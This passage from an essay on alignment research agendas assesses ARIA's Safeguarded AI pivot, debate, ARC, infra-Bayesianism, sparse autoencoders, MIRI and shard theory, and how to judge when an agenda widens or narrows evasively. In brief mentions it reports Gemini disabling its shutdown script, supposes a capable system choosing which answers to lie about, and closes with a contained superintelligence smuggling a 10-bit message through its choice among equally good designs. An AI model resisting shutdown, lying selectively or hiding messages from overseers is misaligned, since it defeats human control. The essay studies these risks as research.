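ARIA never awarded the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said that cancelling so late had not occurred to him, but he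 quickly agreed.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the first strand, which it now calls tooling. The decision makes sense if frontier models can write proofs as well as a specialised system. A proof checker is a small program that accepts only valid proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. Dalrymple added that a checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, because a program can pass tests by cheating, while a valid proof has to show that it works in every case.

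In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving. He doubted that it would help much with modelling before superhuman AI arrived, because experts had already spent millions of hours on the problem. Faster progress in AI weakens this argument most when the system being modelled is code or a circuit design, and less in biology, where researchers lack measurements as well as labour.

### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

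Next, in 2026, ARIA dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as energy networks and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. It let existing projects finish. In one of them, the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the original projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to ARIA, rapid progress has proved this assumption wrong.

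ARIA has been unusually open that events proved its hypothesis wrong, but that hypothesis was about how companies would release AI. ARIA did not find that world models were too inaccurate or that proofs were too hard to write. It has also never put a gatekeeper in charge of a real grid, the experiment that would have settled Dickson's objection.

Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so ARIA would instead work on "societal resilience", starting with software that attackers can't break into. Neither the thesis nor the interview with Dalrymple explains why agreement had become less likely.

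*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had already proposed this use of verification before ARIA changed the programme's aim. One of its eight examples was an AI that would rewrite old software without its bugs, and it described security tools as a partial success that would be worthwhile even if the larger plan failed. The evidence from seL4 and HACMS also supports the new aim much better than the old one. To verify a kernel, engineers need a model of the processor and of what an attacker can do, but they don't need a model of the public. Even that model can be incomplete, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

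However, the new aim deals with less of the original problem. Secure software protects people against hackers who use AI, but it doesn't show whether a powerful AI with legitimate access to a system will behave well. Before ARIA changed course, Hatfield-Dodds said he was broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, but that it was "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". He also doubted that such tools could compete with generally capable AI.

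The programme now partly depends on other people's success at alignment. Ammann writes that how much AI can help ARIA depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, and ARIA is watching whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. An AI can't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could help write a specification that leaves something out, like the one that an empty list satisfies. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Part of the tooling strand therefore aims to help people find hidden assumptions and cases that a specification misses.

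She also accepts a point close to another of Dickson's objections. He had asked how anyone could know that the DNA synthesiser in front of them was the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. The 2024 paper had promised certificates that people could check with minimal trust. One open problem listed in the new thesis is how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof is about this system and not another.

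### One language for every model

The programme's mathematics became more general even as its aim narrowed. Engineers use differential equations for continuous processes, Markov processes for random ones, and Petri nets for events that happen in parallel. Ammann warns in the thesis that hard-coding any one of these languages "would prematurely cap the scope of potential applications", and asks theorists to find a common language for expressing and combining all of them. The language should also allow for uncertainty without probabilities, as infra-Bayesianism does.

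The thesis includes a bet that category theory will supply this language. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Joining an arrow from A to B with one from B to C gives an arrow from A to C. The objects can be anything, so mathematicians can use the same rules to describe circuits, programs and physical processes.

ARIA hopes that proofs can be combined in the same way. Suppose one team proves that a power supply always delivers between 220 and 240 volts, and another proves that a pump runs safely on anything from 210 to 250. When the pump is connected to the supply, both proofs still apply and nobody has to analyse the whole system again. But if the pump draws so much current that the voltage drops, an assumption behind the first proof may no longer hold. Theorists therefore have to work out when proofs can be combined. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead theory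 projects for ARIA, published a paper in April 2026 on doing this for Lyapunov functions.

Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this to the relational model of 1970, the mathematical theory behind most modern databases. Programmers can use one query language for payrolls and library catalogues because the theory doesn't depend on what the data are about.

ARIA is thus no longer tied to one kind of model, but it is heavily committed to category theory as the common language for describing models. If category theory turned out to be a poor choice, ARIA would lose that language, the software that stores models in it, and the results on combining them. The cybersecurity projects would probably survive, because they are meant to apply what formal methods and AI can already do. Proofcraft, for example, verifies seL4 with Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose proof assistant, and doesn't need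 a common language for all of engineering.

Ammann ends the thesis with a list of open questions, such as how fast verification can spread beyond cybersecurity and who will maintain the tools after the programme closes at the end of 2027. She doesn't ask whether category theory is the right foundation, or say what would lead ARIA to give it up. DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders suggests one way to test the choice. Two teams could verify the same system, one with ARIA's tools and the other with existing ones, and compare the time each took and the mistakes each missed. The system would have to combine software with physical parts, because a common language should help most there.

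### Eight projects and a team of attackers

ARIA published its call for cybersecurity proposals on 20 May 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect listed awards of £2.5–3.5 million for each "blue team", which would build and verify software, and £2–3 million for a "red team" to attack the results. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still accepting applications from blue teams, and its *Funding opportunities* page describes a £20 million call for three to six such teams.

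Each blue team must state which attacks its software should withstand and which assumptions its proofs rely on. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and the red team tests each verified system. If the attackers do something a proof was supposed to rule out, there is a mistake in the specification, the proof or the checker. If they get in by a route the assumptions left out, the world model was too narrow. By counting how often each happens, ARIA could replace the 1% in the calculation above with a measured figure, at least for software attacked by people as skilled as the red team.

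The programme as a whole is therefore not as easy to test as its individual projects. Ammann defines success as credible demonstrations on important systems, and says that as AI improves, ARIA will regularly revise what counts as ambitious. Such revision is sensible when nobody can predict what AI will be able to do in a year, but it could also lead ARIA to respond to a disappointing result by changing its target instead of its method.

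ARIA has recruited outsiders more easily than most agendas because it pays them. Its *Funded projects* page lists 22 theory projects, led from universities, companies and private homes in several countries. The titles of at least nine refer to category theory or its diagrams and tools, and Kosoy led another project. Category theorists could start work using mathematics they already knew. ARIA wanted the theorists to produce a single definition of the modelling languages that was about as long as a dissertation. In May 2026 the new thesis still listed this definition as a goal.

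Of the projects ARIA has described, the one on containing AI agents most resembles the gatekeeper. A verified enclosure could prevent an agent from opening files it has no permission to open, whatever the agent was trying to do. It could not stop the agent from misusing the files it was allowed to open, because that would require specifying misuse and modelling the people the agent might harm.

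## How specificity affected testing, progress and outside contribution

The eight agendas differ in how much their researchers fixed in advance and in what happened afterwards. Turner's two theories have separate rows in the table because he held them one after the other.

| Agenda | What its researchers fixed | What could have refuted it | What counted against it | Who outside produced results |
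|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | Credal sets and worst-case values | A proof that no rich set of hypotheses is efficient to learn | Small changes made efficient learning NP-hard | A mentorship team, which built the first agent |
| Debate | The rules of a game and a model of its judge | A winning strategy for liars, or judges who gain nothing | Obfuscated arguments; weak gains for AI judges | Complexity theorists and several groups of experimenters |
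| ARC | Since 2025, the matching sampling principle | A kind of network on which sampling always wins | Sampling did best on deep random networks | Contest entrants |
| Natural abstractions | The definition of a natural latent | Minds that see the same evidence but form different concepts | A false conjecture and a failed proof | A few people who checked proofs and conjectures |
| Power-seeking theorems | Markov decision processes | A counterexample, or trained systems unlike the model | Dreamland; Turner's own doubts about reward | Philosophers |
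| Shard theory | Very little | Unclear until Turner restated parts of it | Nothing decisive | A group that extended the maze experiments |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Fourteen problems, later only the aim of clarity | Nothing its researchers named | Its leaders' loss of hope | Very few people |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations as sparse sums of directions | Simpler tools doing better on useful tasks | Simpler tools did better on several | Many university groups |
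| Safeguarded AI | Formal verification, later also category theory | A gatekeeper that fails on a real grid | Companies released strong AI openly | Teams that ARIA paid |

Some of these differences have little to do with formalism. ARIA had £59 million to spend, while natural abstractions has at most about ten full-time researchers. Debate has been open to criticism since 2018, but ARC's principle only since late 2025. There is also no control group, since nobody ran a second infra-Bayesian programme without the credal sets. Turner's case comes closest to a controlled comparison, but he also changed collaborators. Eight chosen cases can suggest how specificity works but not how large its effect is.

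### Many failed statements, few tested bridges

In at least five of the eight cases, somebody found that a formal statement was false, trivial or badly proved. Examples include Kosoy's conjecture about utility functions, the first definition of stability in debate, and ARC's first version of its principle. None of these failures ended an agenda. The researchers changed the statements, and in debate and at ARC the replacements were clearly better.

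Researchers tested far fewer bridge principles. The clearest tests, of debate and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), did not depend on exact definitions. They were possible because people could play debate as a game and run an SAE on a real model. Infra-Bayesianism is among the most exact of the eight agendas, but it has almost never been tried on AI systems because until 2026 it offered nothing researchers could run.

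Exact definitions helped people interpret a bad result. Barnes and Christiano could trace obfuscated arguments to one assumption in the debate theorem, so theorists knew what to repair. When its SAE probes did badly, DeepMind's team couldn't tell exactly what had failed.

Informal agendas were tested too, but the verdicts depended on the judgment of particular people. Only ARC's staff judged the proposals it received in 2022, and nobody outside MIRI could check MIRI's verdict on its own secret research.

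### When three exact conjectures fell

In October 2026, AI systems refuted three standard hypotheses in theoretical computer science. Each was a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm could perform a certain task.

| Hypothesis | Task | Running time it ruled out | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Decide whether three of *n* numbers add up to zero | *n*^(2−ε), for any ε > 0 | *n*^1.9992 |
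| All-pairs shortest paths | Find the shortest route between every two of *n* places | *n*^(3−ε), for any ε > 0 | *n*^2.9995 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3-SAT: decide whether some choice of *n* yes/no variables makes a formula true | 2^(ε*n*), for some ε > 0 | about 2^(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) |

Theorists had used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard. They did this with reductions, which turn any case of one problem into a case of another. If 3SUM reduces to problem B, a fast enough algorithm for B would also solve 3SUM quickly, so anyone who believed the 3SUM hypothesis had to believe that B has no such algorithm.

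Papers had stated which hypothesis they relied on, so theorists could work out what the refutations affected. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog of Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, lists several dependent results and points out that they may still be true, though they have lost their support. The reductions are still valid "but with no valid source of hardness", as *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) puts it.

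Researchers soon found new support for some of the results. According to *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026), many of the geometric results that relied on 3SUM hold under a different hypothesis, with almost the same proofs. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) did something similar for 3-SAT with a weaker hypothesis from 1990. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than *n*, but eventually faster than *n*^0.99 or any other power of *n* below one. The 1990 hypothesis rules out only exponents like *n*^0.99, so the algorithm doesn't contradict it. Brunner and colleagues list 19 groups of problems, giving the old limit for each and the slightly weaker one that survives. They can't recover distinctions as fine as a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

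Theorists had proved reductions from 3SUM to other problems to show that those problems are hard, but a reduction from 3SUM to a problem B also gives a fast algorithm for 3SUM if B turns out to be easy. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) used existing reductions to turn one new method for multiplying matrices into faster algorithms for a long list of problems, including the comparison of RNA structures. They write that "The hypotheses were made to be tested" and call this a great success for their field.

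Few alignment agendas document which results depend on which assumptions as carefully as debate does. If human judgement proved systematically unreliable, theorists could list the debate theorems that assume it isn't. Nobody could make a comparable list for shard theory or MIRI's work on deconfusion.

The refuted conjectures were also more exact than the beliefs behind them. Theorists thought 3-SAT was hard in practice, and the new algorithm hasn't changed that. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The gain for 3SUM is also tiny, since for a billion numbers *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% below *n*². An alignment conjecture could likewise be refuted without undermining the informal claim behind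 it, or proved without supporting that claim.

### Theorems and AI systems

In most of the formal agendas, researchers made steadier progress within the formalism than on AI systems. Kosoy and Pathak tightened their regret bound the same year the first infra-Bayesian agent could handle only toy problems. ARC has theorems about wide random networks but can't yet explain trained ones. SAE researchers kept lowering reconstruction error but learned little about models from it.

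In each case, improving the formal result took less effort than testing its bridge principle. The difference in effort shrank first for SAEs, because researchers could quickly compare them with a linear probe.

Even a finished theorem may not rule out serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes to prove that certain training methods make an AI system honest in all but a small share ε of cases. If ε is one in 1,000 and the system answers 10,000 questions, about ten answers will be dishonest. Those ten might do little harm if they were random, as standard learning theory treats them, but a capable system might choose which ten questions to lie about.

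Shard theory led to activation steering, which was progress on AI systems but did little to show that shards exist.

A sceptic could say that researchers choose problems because they can prove something about them and justify the choice afterwards, and there is some evidence for this. One of the people who improved Lorell's theorem called it a fun challenge that mattered little to the wider agenda. UK AISI admits that its list of open problems is most detailed on debate partly because its own team has worked on debate. SAE researchers, who were experimenters, showed the same habit when they pursued reconstruction error because it was easy to measure.

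Choosing a provable problem does less harm if the answer could be bad news for the agenda. Kosoy and Pathak's NP-hardness proofs were bad news for their own agenda. Li, Xun and colleagues also got bad news for theirs when they proved that no debate protocol of a certain kind can do much better than their own protocol. Lorell's struggle with his constant was a weaker test by this standard, because Wentworth and Lorell could have worked with either definition of a natural latent.

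Fortnow raises a more general doubt about guarantees in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025), where he complains that conference speakers overrated provably good learning algorithms. He asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because flying has a good safety record. This is a fair criticism of theory about present systems, which build up a record, but it is less convincing for systems that don't exist yet, especially if a first failure could be catastrophic.

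### What outsiders have to learn

The eight agendas combined the cost of learning a formalism with the benefit of a well-posed problem in very different ways.

Outside contribution depended less on how hard the mathematics was than on whether other people already knew it. Complexity theorists could work on debate, and category theorists on Safeguarded AI, with methods they already used. Infra-Bayesianism had its own objects and notation, and the first outside implementation came only after Gelb had written a readable introduction.

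Being easy to join did not help an agenda if its problem was vague. Anyone could enter ARC's 2022 contest or argue about shard theory, but only ARC or Turner could judge whether a contribution was right. Work on SAEs was easy to learn and to score, and it attracted the most contributors.

UK AISI has tried to restate alignment problems in terms that academics already use, so that outsiders have less to learn. Its Alignment Project, a fund launched in July 2025, sorts its research questions by discipline and suggests that readers go straight to the questions in their own field.

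UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes some questions as exact as any in the discipline. One concerns prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims. The proof that Bob can always find good estimates relies on an exponential-time algorithm. UK AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable and asks readers to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample", which a theorist could do without holding any view about AI.

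Other questions on the page are about which definition to use. UK AISI asks whether stability is the right condition for an honest argument, and how to define honesty as something weaker than correctness. It wants the weaker definition because the current theorems guarantee nothing when a question has no perfect answer. A newcomer can't settle these questions by proof alone, since an elegant definition may be useless for training an AI system.

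UK AISI also uses the disciplines to check one another's assumptions. It asks economists whether debate has different equilibria if they model the debaters' limits as something other than computing time. If it does, the existing theorems depend on a choice complexity theorists made for convenience. It asks cognitive scientists to try protocols on people when AI models can't yet carry them out. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks for guarantees about agents that could run on today's largest computers, rather than about ideal learners that no computer can run, and suggests some of Kosoy's constructions as starting points.

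A list of separate problems could encourage the drift that Lakatos saw in Carnap's work. UK AISI guards against this by starting from a safety case. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team breaks a broad claim about safety into smaller problems that people can work on at the same time. Each problem then has a known role in the larger argument, though the researcher who solves it may never need to know that role.

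UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and the total funding available is now £27 million. The grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study the design of rules and incentives, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of training easier to predict.

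These numbers show that many academics will apply for money to work on alignment. The exact questions may not have been what attracted them, because grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and applicants could propose their own problems. Outsiders also seem to need help with the bridge principle even after someone has translated the mathematics, since UK AISI helped shortlisted applicants explain how their projects would reduce risk and offers grantees an expert to discuss ideas with. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

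Outsiders also need to know which published claims they can rely on. *An Alignment Journal*, an announcement by managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, describes a planned peer-reviewed journal that would start with conceptual and theoretical work. The editors want papers that deserve closer checking than a blog post gets but are unlikely to suit a machine-learning conference, for instance because they don't improve a benchmark score. The journal would pay its reviewers. Its advisers include Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, and Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI.

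Each accepted paper would come with a "reviewer abstract", in which reviewers explain who the paper is for, what it contributes and what its caveats are. Such an abstract could have saved Chan, Lang and Jenner much of the work of reconstructing Wentworth's claims from dozens of posts. But the journal would judge papers mainly on whether they are sound and deepen understanding, and would not try to predict their long-term effects. It could therefore certify a theorem and leave the bridge principle for others to test.

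### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, a group that committed to a formalism also committed years of its members' time to proofs. AI has changed this quickly. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics, though its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. An Anthropic model found the 3SUM algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar ideas with other algebraic identities, without success.

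Resolution, the safety start-up formerly called Sequent, has already used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of a major theorem in geometry that it needs for a theory of how networks learn. A researcher first worked with agents to draw up a 112-page plan. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced some 600,000 lines of Lean. The cost was far below that of years of expert labour, but an outsider without funding still couldn't afford it.

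When proofs take little time and money, trying out a formalism is less risky. A group can write down two rival definitions, find out within weeks which one leads to useful theorems, and drop the other before anyone has built a career on it. A false conjecture also wastes less work if a machine finds the counterexample. But this doesn't make bridge principles any easier to test. It could also make drift worse, because researchers would now be able to write papers on the sub-problems that kept Carnap busy for years as fast as someone could fund them.

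The bottleneck is choosing the right statement and understanding the answer. As with ARIA's specifications, a person still has to confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. Szeider did this for OpenAI's result and found that the Lean version correctly expresses a slightly weaker bound. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, labels the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

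In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recommends a statement on hiring by a group of theory faculty. They advise departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to examine more carefully than before how well the candidate understands them. Alignment funders have the same reason to stop judging work by the number of theorems it produces.

A readily available prover can't supply the definition of "mechanistic" that ARC's principle lacks. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives only a working rule for the word, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. An AI system given only the principle's two exact bounds could satisfy them with random sampling, and ARC's researchers would have to reject the answer by hand.

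## When widening an agenda is healthy and when it is evasive

Researchers can respond to a bad result by widening their agenda, which means restating its aim or method in more general or less formal terms. The wider agenda may fit the evidence better. It may also be so loose that no later result could count against it, in which case the researchers have avoided a verdict. Since the 1930s, philosophers of science have argued about how to tell these two cases apart.

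### Popper's rule and Feyerabend's objection

Popper accepted that logic alone never forces a scientist to give up a theory. *The Duhem-Quine Thesis Reconsidered* (2013) quotes the passage in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* where he considers two ways of escaping refutation. A scientist can add an assumption or change a definition solely to save the theory. Popper's answer was a rule of conduct that allows such a rescue but requires a new test afterwards. If scientists find that someone has rescued a theory in this way, they should "test it afresh, and reject it, as circumstances may require" (quoted in Forrester, *Popper vs Conventionalism*, 2017).

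*The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* gives a newer definition, which counts a solution as ad hoc if no explanation backs it or it doesn't diagnose the problem. By this standard, the stability condition in debate is not ad hoc, because it explains which arguments let a dishonest debater hide a flaw.

Lakatos wanted a changed theory to predict something its rivals did not. He later accepted an amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count too, as long as nobody designed the core of the programme to explain it. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it. But he had built general relativity to solve other problems, so the explanation still counted in its favour.

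Paul Feyerabend objected that nobody can tell from these standards when to quit. If funders cut off every degenerating programme, they would kill some that were about to recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an embarrassing example. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by people's environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that later generations scored far higher than earlier ones in the same populations. Heredity could not explain that, and the environmental programme took the lead.

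If nobody acts on the verdict, however, Feyerabend saw little difference between Lakatos's standards and having none. He compared them to a police force that may judge people but never arrest them. Lakatos replied that a philosopher's job was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists. He accepted that people could keep working on a degenerating programme if they openly admitted its failures. The encyclopedia reports finding no developed answer to Feyerabend in Lakatos's surviving letters to him, and treats the problem as still open.

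In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to see where it leads. Scientists can reasonably pursue a theory they don't accept if it has recently been solving problems quickly. A poor record may therefore be a good reason not to rely on a theory without being a reason to stop all work on it.

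### Five questions about a change of direction

These arguments suggest five questions to ask when researchers widen an agenda:

1. Did a named result or event cause the change? If not, the change probably diagnoses nothing.
2. Did the researchers record the earlier claim as failed or dropped? Lakatos asked for at least this much honesty.
3. Does the wider version still rule something out? Popper's new test is impossible otherwise.
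4. Has it produced results that the old version could not? Lakatos would count these as progress.
5. Is there a date or condition for the next verdict? This is a practical response to Feyerabend, since people who set one have to decide at some point whether to continue.

An agenda is worrying when it rules nothing out and also sets no date or condition for judging whether it has succeeded, because its researchers then have no way to discover that they are wrong. Either problem alone is weak evidence of evasion.

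| Question | Safeguarded AI | Sparse autoencoders at DeepMind | MIRI, from 2018 | Turner's move to shard theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named cause? | Yes, faster AI progress and less hope of agreement | Yes, a failed test and similar results elsewhere | Partly, a fear that AI would arrive too soon | Yes, an argument about reward |
| Earlier claim recorded? | Partly | Yes | Only for the secret research | Yes |
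| Still rules something out? | Individual projects do | Individual projects do | No | Very little until he restated parts of it |
| New results? | Too early to tell | Some | Record too thin | Yes, but they barely test the theory |
| Next verdict? | A date but no condition for failure | Only for individual projects | None | Conditions but no date |

### Safeguarded AI's unanswered sceptics

Dalrymple's original thesis for Safeguarded AI challenged three sceptical claims. The first was that nobody can write a mathematical definition of safety that covers a system's effects outside the computer. In response, ARIA would build a modelling tool that experts without mathematical training could use. The second was that an AI trained to provably meet such a specification would not be economically competitive. ARIA planned to show in simulation that a certified controller could perform better than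 uncertified ones and cope better with shocks. The third was that everyone would choose mainstream AI anyway, so ARIA wanted to get an organisation to run a gatekeeper-protected system in production.

ARIA later cancelled the machine-learning strand and the main funding call for physical systems. It was open about both decisions, but Ammann's new thesis does not revisit the three claims, all of which remain unanswered. She still hopes to extend the work to physical systems and leaves open whether ARIA will hold another funding call in 2027.

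The original thesis also included rough thresholds. Dalrymple thought countries might agree to use powerful AI only with quantitative safety guarantees if they believed that the research would take less than 15 years and that AI used this way would deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. These thresholds gave critics much more specific claims to dispute than the new definition of success, which is credible demonstrations on important systems.

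In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple explained why he had given up on the agreement. He cited a late-2025 Reuters report about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. He argued that whether or not the project succeeds, China's leaders now have enough reason to expect success that a joint slowdown no longer makes strategic sense.

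He still considers the method technically feasible, and estimates that tasks suited to it generate 5–12% of economic output. That measure is not quite the same as his original 5%, but the estimate suggests he still accepts the economic case for the method and no longer accepts the political one. ARIA has thus explained why it changed course better than it has recorded what work the change left undone.

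### DeepMind, MIRI and Turner

DeepMind's team documented the cause best. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would ever help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They chose a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage, and reported that simple probes did better. They said they would consider returning to SAE research if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the core problems.

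"Significant" is vague, but the team also suggested making it precise by reusing a failed test as a yardstick for later SAEs. For example, the condition for returning could be that an SAE probe matches a linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The pragmatic programme that followed has no comparable condition for its own failure. It has produced some useful results, such as the explanation of why Gemini disabled its shutdown script. Researchers could have read the model's reasoning to find this out under the old agenda, but they had less reason to try that first.

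MIRI did worst. When Soares described the institute's aim as deconfusion in 2018, he cited no result that counted against the 14 problems listed in 2014. MIRI's researchers had branched out mainly because they feared running out of time. The new aim ruled nothing out, and the only failure MIRI recorded was that of the secret research it had begun in 2017. Because MIRI never published that research, nobody outside MIRI can say whether the wider agenda achieved anything the list of problems could not. Most of its public work from those years would have fitted under the old headings.

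MIRI's leaders announced in 2020 that their main project had largely failed, and later gave policy priority over research, so it would be unfair to accuse them of protecting their agenda.

Turner left a much better record of what he changed. He put a warning at the top of his own post about the theorems and explained which assumption he now rejected. His new work also led to activation steering, which could not have come from theorems about optimal policies, since they do not describe the inside of a network. But the mouse that went to either the cheese or the corner provides little support for shard theory. Zahar's amendment would let Turner count behaviour that people already knew about, but goal misgeneralization explains it too. He stated what would disprove his later predictions about reward, but not when he expects an answer.

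### Evidence against the formalism, or events outside it

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether the researchers would have made the same change if their formalism had worked perfectly. DeepMind's team would not have given SAEs lower priority if SAE probes had performed best. Turner would probably have kept working on his theorems if he had still believed they described trained systems. In both cases, outsiders can learn something from the change about the formalism or its connection to real AI.

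ARIA would have had good reason to cancel its £18 million grant even if every world model had been accurate, because general-purpose models were acquiring the same skills. When it announced the change, ARIA wrote that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged". That was consistent with cancelling the grant, since faster AI progress is not evidence for or against gatekeepers. The programme's main claim is as untested as it was in 2024. MIRI's case is mixed, because it feared running out of time for reasons outside its research, but its leaders' later pessimism was partly a judgment on the research itself.

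Faster AI progress is a convenient explanation because nearly every alignment agenda of the past few years could have used it at any time. It is more convincing if researchers say beforehand how fast is too fast. In 2022 Dalrymple estimated that his plan would take 5 to 10 years, which meant finishing between 2027 and 2032. He now thinks it would have needed to be ready already. ARIA could point to measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, showing that recent models had exceeded expectations. But Dalrymple's surprise when a colleague suggested stopping the grant implies that ARIA had not decided in advance what level of progress would make the grant pointless.

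### When narrowing is evasive

Narrowing an agenda usually makes it easier to test, but that doesn't always make narrowing the honest choice. *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos's early work on mathematics, shows when it does. The book follows the history of Euler's conjecture that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

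Mathematicians can respond by limiting the theorem to solids without tunnels. This is healthy if they find the step in the proof that a tunnel breaks and write the limit into the theorem. Proving the limited theorem while still telling engineers that it covers picture frames would be evasive. Alignment researchers do the equivalent when they replace a hard question with a tractable one but claim the same relevance to safety as before.

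ARC is open to this charge. In 2021 it asked how to make an AI reveal what it knows about a stolen diamond. Its theorems are now about the average outputs of random networks, and an estimator that always outputs zero can meet ARC's standard for very rare catastrophes. When sampling did well in the public contest, the organisers moved to networks that suited ARC's methods better. Christiano still presents the agenda as a way to lower the risk of an AI takeover.

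The best defence of ARC against the charge of evasion is that it has said plainly what is missing. Winer acknowledges that nobody at ARC can yet explain how anomaly detection would work. Christiano gives the most ambitious version about a 10% chance of success, so his estimate of the benefit already allows for probable failure. ARC has also made some of its claims bolder, by promising to explain everything a chess model has learned. This is enough to clear ARC of evasion for now. The defence would fail if ARC still could not explain small trained networks in August 2027 and moved on to further kinds of random computation without lowering its estimate of how much the work reduces the risk.

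Infra-Bayesianism has narrowed in practice, though its formalism has stayed the same. Kosoy wants a theory of agents that can support a method of alignment, but many recent theorems are about bandit problems, and the efficient learner works only when the possible outcomes form a ball. Lakatos saw it as a warning sign when researchers solve only problems they created themselves. The monotonicity principle was such a problem, because it came from the original definition of the bridge transform and not from anything known about AI.

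Kosoy can answer that she had already raised the question of how much computation learning would require in her 2023 plan. Any theory of real agents has to address that question, so it is not an artifact of the formalism. She and Pathak also published hardness results that were unwelcome for their own agenda. The theorems are therefore an honest kind of narrowing.

Her argument for their relevance is harder to defend, because it implies that every fundamental question about agency is relevant to alignment. She could fix this by naming a set of hypotheses rich enough for some real task and saying what she would give up if that set had no efficient learner.

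### Exploring an idea and offering a guarantee

People developing new ideas may object that these tests would have stopped them at the start. Shard theory inspired the maze experiments before anyone could define a shard, and a reviewer who insisted on a definition in July 2022 might have prevented those experiments. Wentworth likewise has to discard many sketches before he finds a definition that works.

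Laudan's distinction resolves most of this. A funder who pays for a year of exploration is deciding what to pursue and can support several vague ideas at once. If one fails, the loss is mainly some money and a few researchers' time. The funder can also set an early limit, as DeepMind's team does by allowing about two weeks for free exploration. Even researchers on a very young agenda can explain why it changed and admit which claims they have dropped, since that takes only a few paragraphs. They need more time to make risky predictions and produce new results.

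That allowance should end when someone offers the idea as a reason to trust an AI system. Operators who rely on a guarantee have accepted it in Laudan's sense, and other people may be harmed if it is wrong. They need to know what the guarantee rules out and what evidence would make its authors withdraw it.

Dalrymple has made claims of both kinds. He now also hopes that AI systems are becoming wise enough to want what is good, and puts the risk of catastrophe below 5%. The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview quote him as saying "I can't even transfer the evidence", and he encourages people to question the models themselves. That is a reasonable way to explore a hunch, but it gives a regulator no grounds for accepting his figure.

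In the same interview, he described how people could safely use a superintelligent AI they did not trust. They would keep it in a secure container and let out only answers to problems with a single best solution. Suppose they ask for the design of a protective mask, and 1,024 designs are equally good. The AI could smuggle out a 10-bit message by choosing among them. Dalrymple would therefore add perhaps 50 tie-breaking criteria, such as the smoothest shape, until the AI could prove that only one design was best.

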